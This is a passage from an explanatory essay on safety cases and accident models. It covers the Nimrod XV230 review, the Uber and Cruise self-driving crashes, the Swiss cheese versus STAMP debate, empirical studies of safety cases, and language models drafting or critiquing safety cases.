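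| Air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base | Nobody involved them, and very few knew that the safety case existed |
| Senior officers above the project team | They concentrated on cuts and reorganisation |

These checks did not fail independently, because the project team and QinetiQ both relied on what BAE Systems told them at the meetings. One misleading presentation was enough to make both checks fail. Either organisation could have noticed the problem by counting the hazards still marked "Open", which required no understanding of ducts or fuel systems.

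Pressure on the ministry weakened the layer above. *The Nimrod Review* covers this in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years, and a reorganisation removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The project team's leader told the review of feeling "abandoned". In 1998 an official team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people and working aircraft. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September.

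BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found a deeper cause: nearly everyone involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case was therefore a paperwork exercise. The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind shows only that the fleet would probably have fewer than one every ten years. Many of those years also came before the permanent refuelling system and the aircraft's heavy use over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had become used to them. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured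 on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

People who assume an aircraft is safe will look for documents that confirm it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, not whether the analysis was right. Haddon-Cave also warns about goal structuring notation. He had seen diagrams yards long, and he thought putting a claim of safety at the top could tempt authors to work backwards from that conclusion.

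Cullen had heard similar complaints years before the Nimrod was lost, when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable if used properly, but he recommended changing their form. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to call them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The ministry would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one concise case, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by a single register of risks. He also called for an independent regulator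 of military airworthiness, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The new name was not adopted everywhere, and a ministry procedure still refers to safety cases throughout.

Involving the crews is probably the best of these proposals, because they knew how the aircraft behaved in service and had the strongest reason to care. An in-house team can still get an assessment wrong, as the ministry's own team did when it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, but it is unclear who would then challenge it. A short case is easier to challenge, but some evidence is unavoidably long, such as test results for a pedestrian detector in hundreds of combinations of weather and light. Cullen suggested a sensible compromise for the railways, where the safety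 case would describe the methods used and state where to find the details.

### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are good at showing how a particular argument failed. Haddon-Cave traced H73 from the list of hazards through the handover meetings to the final rating, and identified who should have stopped it at each step. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. That is likely, because the hazard was already on the list, but his conclusion assumes that the ministry would have acted on a clear warning. Occidental did not act on one after the rigger's death in 1987.

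Haddon-Cave's broader diagnosis is harder to confirm because an inquiry has no comparison group. Suppose 80% of military safety cases are too long and written by consultants. About 80% of the aircraft that crash will have had such a safety case, even if length and authorship make no difference to safety. Haddon-Cave believed these faults were widespread, so finding them in the Nimrod's safety case is weak evidence that they caused the crash. The same applies to budget cuts and reorganisations, which many organisations go through without losing an aircraft. The evidence about H73 is much stronger because it concerns the hazard that destroyed XV230.

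Inquiries also can't show how often safety cases prevent accidents. If a good safety case had led the ministry to fit fire suppression in the Nimrod's bay, the crew might have put out a small fire and landed, and nobody would have held an inquiry. The regulator's correspondence is the closest thing to a record of such successes. By March 1995 HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, operators installed new equipment and improved the fire protection on escape routes, but nobody knows which of those changes, if any, later saved a life.

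## Self-driving car accidents and the dispute over the Swiss cheese model

Investigators of self-driving car accidents have much better evidence than Haddon-Cave, who had to explain the Nimrod fire with most of the wreckage missing. The cars record what their sensors detect and how their software responds, often to within a hundredth of a second. Two American accidents left especially detailed records: an Uber test car's fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi's collision in San Francisco in October 2023. These accidents are also a good test of Reason's model, which some safety researchers consider unsuited to modern systems.

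### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS was driving itself through Tempe at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

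| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
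| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following a lane. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay still. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her.

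Uber had not designed the software to anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company knew that people did this. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they saw such crossings routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. As with Hazard H73 on the Nimrod, people in the organisation knew about the hazard, but the design did not deal with it.

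### One second without braking

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

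When that second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. It was already too late to prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the woman at a little over 30 mph if it had started braking at once within that limit. With the higher limit Uber adopted after the accident, the speed would have been about 22 mph. Earlier recognition would have helped far more. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time.

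The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched them off whenever its ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems tried to brake. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British car safety group, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the accident, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes.

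The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. The operator looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The experiments on inattention suggest that such a lapse was foreseeable, especially since the operator had already completed the route 73 times.

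### The defences at Tempe that shared a cause

| Defence | What went wrong | Connection with other defences |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's detection software | It never recognised a pedestrian | Its late warning left too little time to brake |
| Uber's emergency braking | It waited, then did not brake hard | Uber relied on the operator |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had switched it off | Uber relied on the operator |
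| A second person in the car | Uber had stopped using one | Uber relied on the remaining operator |
| The operator | The operator was looking at a phone | Nobody else was checking the road |
| Supervisors | They rarely reviewed video of operators | They could have discovered the phone use |

Uber had removed or weakened three of these defences, assuming that an attentive operator would compensate, so the operator's inattention was a common-cause failure. For a third of the trip, the car had almost no working defence against hitting a pedestrian its software did not recognise.

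Each decision had an understandable reason, and the danger came mainly from their combination. Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms and switched off the Volvo system to avoid interference. Removing the second person, about five months before the crash, let Uber run more test cars, and a new tablet had already made unusual events easier to record.

Nobody had the full-time job of considering that combination. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The company had cameras facing its operators and had identified 18 who broke its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked video of the operator in the crash.

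Arizona provided little check either, since it required no application for tests with an operator on board. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture.

### San Francisco: the first impact

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. After its accident, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed their reports with a California regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines and drew safety lessons, which the lawyers had left out of their review.

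On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of an approaching Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan in that lane hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

The Cruise car had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions put her and the Nissan on a collision course. But the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so it took no precautions.

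Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The software sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver could not have stopped in 0.78 seconds, but one who saw the Nissan hit her and took 1.5 seconds to react would have had about 11 metres left, enough to stop with moderate braking. Exponent cites reaction times of two to three seconds for unexpected hazards at night, so some drivers would have stopped and others would have hit her.

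### A safety manoeuvre that caused harm

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over was meant to be a safety measure, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Engineers therefore program automated vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop somewhere out of the way. Koopman notes that this term overstates the safety of the stop, since the car may not stop in the least dangerous place available. Cruise had also faced strong criticism for robotaxis that blocked traffic, which may have encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

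Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on which side of the car had been hit, and it wrongly identified this collision as a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that, according to Exponent, three errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The software treated any object it could not identify as a possible person, but this did not prevent the car from moving. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

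Her body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car because it registered the slip as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A defence designed for a different problem had limited the harm without detecting a person.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, the staff would have been well placed to help, because their slightly delayed video showed the collision throwing the pedestrian onto the car's bonnet.

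### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met several public bodies that day, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed its driverless cars. It planned to play a video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments did see the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

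Cruise's written reports to NHTSA after one day and ten days omitted the dragging, which it first included in the 30-day report. The video it showed journalists ended before the car began to pull over, so it did not show the dragging. Senior managers were concentrating on correcting early news stories that had not mentioned the Nissan. This preoccupation weakened several channels of disclosure at once, much as one misleading presentation had caused two checks on the Nimrod to fail.

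Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive them. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview any regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

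The disclosure mattered for the safety of everyone else near a Cruise car, because the company kept its fleet running after the accident. Regulators could not judge whether the fleet should stay on the road until they knew that the software could drive on with a person trapped under the car. The chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event". Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

### The case against the Swiss cheese model

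Nancy Leveson, who ran the launch interceptor experiment with John Knight, argues that Reason merely reinvented an older model. In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich had compared an accident to a row of dominoes, in which the first to fall brings down the rest. Leveson considers both models too linear, and says they lead investigators to look for a chain of failures with a single root cause, usually somebody's mistake, and to neglect the wider system. She also objects that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because the components interact in ways nobody planned for.

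According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks the Swiss cheese model presents an organisation as static and made of separate parts, which encourages managers to check each part and overlook how the parts work together. He also stresses that disasters can develop from "small banalities and subtleties of normal work". Uber's decision to remove the second person after introducing a better tablet is a good example.

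Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be software, a driver, a manager or a regulator. It issues commands to keep a process within safe limits, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a model of the current situation. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, often because feedback is missing or the controller's model is wrong.

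The hazard analysis based on STAMP examines each command before an accident happens. Analysts ask what would happen if the controller failed to give the command when it was needed, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it for too long. The two accidents fit this scheme well:

| Controller | Inadequate control | Wrong model or missing feedback |
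|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Did not brake in time | It predicted that the woman would stay still or follow the next lane |
| Uber's managers | Left one operator to monitor the car alone | They saw little video of how operators behaved |
| Cruise's software | Pulled over when it should have stayed still | It classified the collision as a side impact |
| The DMV | Let the fleet keep running at first | It says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging |

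### The defence

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that both critics misrepresent the model. A falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, but in Reason's model, the next layer will normally stop a hazard that gets through the one before it, so no single failure is enough to cause the accident. Each failure is a "but-for" cause, meaning the accident would not have happened without it.

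Hopkins also rejects the claim that Reason blames individuals and neglects the system. Reason traced mistakes back to the organisation and recognised that latent conditions could exist for years before an accident. Hopkins accuses Dekker of confusing explanation with prediction. Investigators only need to find something that would have prevented the accident and that somebody could change, without showing that the accident was bound to happen.

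Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics mostly attack the simple picture from Reason's 2000 article. A 1993 version shows management decisions weakening defences directly, without any unsafe act by front-line staff. A 1995 version, which Reason soon abandoned, comes close to Leveson's approach because it describes an accident as a loss of control and uses two-way arrows for feedback. Hopkins, too, considers STAMP very similar to Reason's work, and he finds nothing wrong with it.

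Both sides have some personal or commercial interest in the dispute. Hopkins wrote for a volume in Reason's honour. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy together, and that people selling rival models have a reason to criticise the Swiss cheese model. These interests partly explain why the dispute is heated, but they don't show who is right.

### Dominoes or separate defences?

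The Tempe accident supports Hopkins's interpretation of the model. Although the software failed to recognise the woman, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and the Volvo system might well have done so. The NTSB analysed the accident much as Reason would have, describing the "layers of safety redundancy" that Uber had removed and tracing the operator's inattention to the company's management.

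But the defences at Tempe were not separate either. The software would not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, so the late prediction of a collision prevented hard braking. This is fairly close to one domino knocking over another. Hopkins acknowledges in a footnote that barriers are often not independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the rest, but says this "is not the fault of the model".

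That is a fair defence of Reason, because in his model latent conditions can open holes in several layers at once. It is less help to engineers who have never seen his earlier, better diagram and know only the familiar picture, which shows the holes but not what connects them. In a 2005 survey that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, Perneger showed the familiar picture to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only about half understood the arrow as a path to an accident, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to improve safety.

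Hopkins notes that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes and recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control. Quinn Emanuel's report states that the San Francisco accident would not have happened but for the Nissan driver. This is true, but Cruise cannot control other people's driving. The causes it could control included the software's failure to respond to the first collision and the decision to let the car move without human approval.

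### When nothing is broken

Leveson's point about components that work as intended is stronger. Uber's ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it delayed braking as Uber had designed it to. Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the Cruise car.

Reason's model can represent such cases if a hole means any weakness in a defence, including a bad design. That definition makes the model more accurate but less useful as a guide to what to look for. STAMP gives more guidance. In Uber's case, it would lead analysts to ask what the software does when its classification of an object keeps changing, and which command the brakes follow when two systems issue them. The second question helps to explain why the Volvo system was off. Uber's and Volvo's systems needed to control the same brakes, so adding Volvo's was more complicated than adding an independent layer of defence.

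However, "working as intended" can overstate how well the software performed. The Cruise software lost track of a person and misjudged where the car had hit her. No part was broken, but the developers intended neither error and would want to correct both, whichever theory of accidents they preferred.

### A defence that can injure people

The San Francisco accident is the harder one to explain with the Swiss cheese model. In the model, a slice either blocks a hazard or lets it through. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was meant to prevent one hazard, a car stopped in traffic, but after the initial collision it caused a second and probably worse accident.

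A supporter of the model could draw a second row of slices for the hazard "the car moves with a person underneath". The slices would include detecting the person, which failed; getting approval from remote staff, which Cruise had not required; and stopping when a wheel slips, which happened late. This is a reasonable account of the dragging, but somebody has to realise that pulling over can be dangerous before drawing the second row. Nothing in the diagram prompts them to consider this, whereas the analysis based on STAMP involves checking when each command would be unsafe.

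Cruise staff described the accident as an "insane hypothetical", according to Quinn Emanuel's report, and people with that attitude might have dismissed the scenario even if it had come up in a STAMP workshop. Either model is also easy to fit to an accident after reading the investigation. A fairer test would be to give separate teams the designs of several vehicles, have each team use one of the methods, and compare the dangers they found with what later happened on the road.

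STAMP also accounts more naturally for the failure to inform regulators, treating it as missing feedback to a controller that could have stopped the fleet. Reason's model can include the company's attitude to regulators as a latent condition, but it offers less guidance on what information the company and regulators should exchange.

The main question for a safety case with several defences is how often they will all fail together, and STAMP is weaker at answering it. A STAMP analysis can show that the operator, the delayed braking and the disabled Volvo system all depend on one person's attention, but it does not estimate how often that person looks away. The Swiss cheese model does not provide an estimate either, but it does keep attention on the combined performance of the defences, which engineers can then try to measure.

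The campus shuttle's developer could first use STAMP to find out when each protective action might cause harm, then check whether the defences against each hazard have shared causes of failure. The first step might lead to a rule that the shuttle stays still after any impact until the supervisor has checked underneath it by camera. That rule creates a new hazard if the shuttle blocks an ambulance, so the safety case would also have to show that the supervisor can respond quickly, even when several shuttles need help at once.

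## Studies of how safety cases are written and reviewed

Researchers could in principle test whether safety cases make systems safer by comparing projects that have them with projects that don't. Very few have tried, and much of the evidence is the opinions of people who work with safety cases.

### Seven claims and little evidence

NASA paid for the broadest study of the subject. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. (Knight is the John Knight of the launch interceptor experiment.) They identified seven claims that people make for safety cases and other assurance cases:

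- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information better.
- They deal with modern certification problems.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of the seven is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt, and the first is almost true by definition. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the study relied entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviewees' accounts of their own work. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

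Habli and colleagues also argue that safety cases should be compared with other safety work that a company could have spent the money on. They consider it too easy a test to ask only whether safety cases do any good. They outline a study of aircraft software that developers justify with either a GSN safety case, a table showing that every hazard is tolerable, or the documents that the aviation software standard requires. The researchers would count the safety events caused by the software over five years.

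Such a study would be expensive, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice. It would also need many projects. If projects without safety cases had one such event each on average, and safety cases halved the number, researchers would need nearly 50 projects of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result also might not apply to other systems. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might do little for the software in an airliner's wheel brakes but reduce accidents with an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself.

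HSE estimated that expected deaths on 13 offshore installations fell by about 70%. This is probably the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but the figure came from the operators' own forecasts.

### A case for the Large Hadron Collider

A few researchers have tested the more modest claim that writing a case helps engineers find doubts about a system. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) studied the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A single beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so if the beam becomes unstable, a protection system has to divert it into a large graphite block before it damages the machine.

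Four people wrote a case for this protection system from public documents, using eliminative argumentation. It took them 91.9 working days, and they recorded 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case and confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had considered relevant. Ten of these concerned risks that the public documents did not cover in detail. The experts found six other relevant defeaters that the team had missed or misclassified, so Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 94% of the relevant defeaters.

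These results probably make the method look better than it is. The CERN experts may have already known about all ten risks, since the study checked only what the public documents covered. The experts added only one entirely new defeater, but they were editing a finished case. Having them list their own doubts first would have been a harder test.

Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system. But they did not try another method on the same system, so nobody knows what the same people would have found in 92 days of conventional hazard analysis. Three of the four authors work for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

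Each member of the team wrote the argument for one subsystem, and in joint reviews they found six places where one subsystem's argument depended on another's. For example, the argument for the equipment that absorbs a diverted beam relied on the beam having a normal density, which a different subsystem was responsible for. The team found all six dependencies through defeaters. That may be partly because they spent much of their meetings discussing defeaters, but it suggests that asking "what would make this claim false?" is a good way to find connections between layers of defence.

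### Fallacies in published safety cases

Other researchers have looked for mistakes in published safety cases. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reported on three safety cases, which covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and a single air traffic system for the whole of Europe. Two reviewers separately read each argument, then agreed on which of their criticisms were valid.

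| Safety case | Fallacies found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole-airspace system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fallacy was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For instance, the safety case for reduced separation includes the claim that there is enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. It gives four reasons, but three are only statements that somebody has specified some part of the training.

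The whole-airspace case argues that the airspace is safe because each region is safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers noticed this mistake, which matters for any system with several parts. Concluding that the campus shuttle is safe because each of its layers passed its own tests would be the same mistake.

They agreed on little else, and only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both. That comparison is slightly unfair, because 15 of the 45 were repetitions of one bad inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 fallacies, of which reviewer A found 24, reviewer B found 12 and both found 5.

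B found 5 of A's 24 fallacies, or about a fifth. If B found the same share of all the fallacies, there were about 58, of which both reviewers missed about 27. The true number could be higher if some fallacies are hard for everybody to spot, just as two pedestrian detectors tend to miss the same people. It could be lower because A knew more about logic and the two may have been looking for different things. The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is only five, but the second reviewer was clearly worth having, and two reviewers were probably not enough.

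The sample is too small to show how common fallacies are. Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that non-specialists could follow, and two of the three were preliminary. For those two, they read only the diagrams, so the full text might have answered some of their criticisms. A fallacy means that the argument fails to show that a system is safe, but the system may still be safe.

### What practitioners report

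Interviews give some idea of why reviewers miss things. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main complaints. An air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to find the argument in all this material, usually know less about the system than its developers do, and may comment on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

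Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* The interviewees generally found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues in other disciplines and for managing safety issues. But they complained about poor software tools, a shortage of experienced people, and safety cases that were badly integrated with the rest of the engineering work.

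Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked 19 practitioners how they decide whether to believe a case. The most common methods were review by colleagues, searches for defeaters and comparison with checklists. Interviewees preferred these to numerical measures of confidence, which they did not fully trust. They also said that assessing confidence properly took extra work and that the guidance on it was inadequate.

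In a review summarised by Viger and colleagues, Mark Sujan and colleagues compared health care with six British industries that use safety cases. They concluded that safety cases might make safety management in health care more structured, but that researchers still had to show this empirically.

Praise from interviewees is weak evidence that safety cases work, because people who write them for a living have reasons to value them. Habli and colleagues observe that, at worst, writing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable. Interviewees' complaints are probably more reliable, since they had less reason to exaggerate them. Even professional guidance depends mainly on expert opinion. The Safety-Critical Systems Club developed its guidance on assurance cases by consensus among authors, reviewers and assessors.

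### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In her view, engineers already try to build safe systems, so a document explaining why they succeeded will mostly repeat what they have thought of. She recommends that safety analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

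An engineer who has to show that the campus shuttle detects pedestrians might present a thousand successful detections, while one who has to find a way for the shuttle to hit somebody is more likely to think of the parked van.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that several of Leveson's criticisms echo those Haddon-Cave made after the loss of the Nimrod. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

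Defenders of safety cases argue that an independent reviewer can correct the author's bias. Leveson doubts this, and the safety researcher Andrew Rae explained her view in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, as being that a safety case draws the regulator into the author's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if this bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation. A contributor to another discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submitted the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases.

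Ladkin has a point, because an inspector with a checklist also depends on what the manufacturer chooses to submit. But a colleague's impression that assessors are unbiased is weak evidence, since people are bad at noticing a bias they share. Independence also achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the documents, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

A better response to confirmation bias is to have authors argue against their own safety cases. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends that developers search for defeaters and record them in the case. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system used in safety-critical products, asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe and then tries to eliminate each argument. By the company's own assessment, this puts confirmation bias to good use and appears to make its cases more honest.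 However, according to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

This reply accepts most of Leveson's argument. Engineers who spend their time looking for ways the system could fail are doing what Leveson recommends, and the safety case becomes the record of their search. A team under pressure may still record only the doubts it knows how to answer.

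Some defenders also say Leveson is wrong about when engineers write safety cases. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that this happens only at the end of a project, and Viger and colleagues note that a case written alongside the design can influence it. Early drafting makes problems cheaper to fix once someone finds them, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone more willing to look for them, and an engineer who has defended a claim for three years may find it harder to give up.

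A fairly cheap experiment could test Leveson's objection. Researchers could give engineers a vehicle design with 20 planted hazards, ask one group to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe and another to show that it is not, and count the hazards each group finds. A third group could write a safety case with defeaters, to test whether defeaters help engineers find more hazards.

### Safety cases drafted by AI

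Language models could do much of the work that practitioners complain about. In one experiment that Viger and colleagues describe, Sivakumar and colleagues gave a model a description of a system, the top of the argument and a list of the available evidence. The model reproduced parts of three real cases with "moderate" success. Researchers have since tried more ambitious tasks. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang used language models to generate a safety case for a self-driving system, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses AI agents to draft cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

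Similarity to a human-written safety case is a poor measure of quality. If the human authors used irrelevant evidence, as in the aircraft separation case, a model that reproduces their argument perfectly will also reproduce the fallacy.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA's Graydon and Lehman (2025) set out to discover "whether there was any science behind the buzz". According to Parasoft, a maker of software testing tools, their report cautioned against using language models for these purposes.

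A model may invent evidence, which a reviewer can catch by checking whether the cited report exists. It is harder to notice when a real report doesn't support the claim. For example, a model might cite 300 drills as evidence that the supervisor stops the shuttle in time, when the drills recorded only whether the supervisor noticed the pedestrian. An engineer who had run the drills would probably remember this, but a reviewer who sees only the model's summary may not ask what they recorded.

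AI drafting could also remove part of the benefit of writing a safety case. In slides titled *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better. If so, an AI could produce a better document but leave the developer knowing less about the shuttle. Engineers could guard against this by writing the main argument themselves before they see the AI's version.

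### AI that looks for flaws

Using a model to look for defeaters is less risky than using it to write the argument, because an invented doubt mostly wastes an engineer's time, while invented evidence can create false confidence. People also seem better suited to checking proposed defeaters. In the breast screening experiments, readers were better at rejecting the AI's false alarms than at finding the cancers it missed.

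Viger and colleagues report that some of their team tested AI-generated defeaters on six cases, including the one for CERN. Engineers found the suggestions helpful and considered a wider range of doubts. Other groups found that models suggest many of the same defeaters as people do. This overlap suggests that the models are competent, but developers gain most from doubts that people had not thought of. Engineers who receive a long list may also stop searching for doubts themselves.

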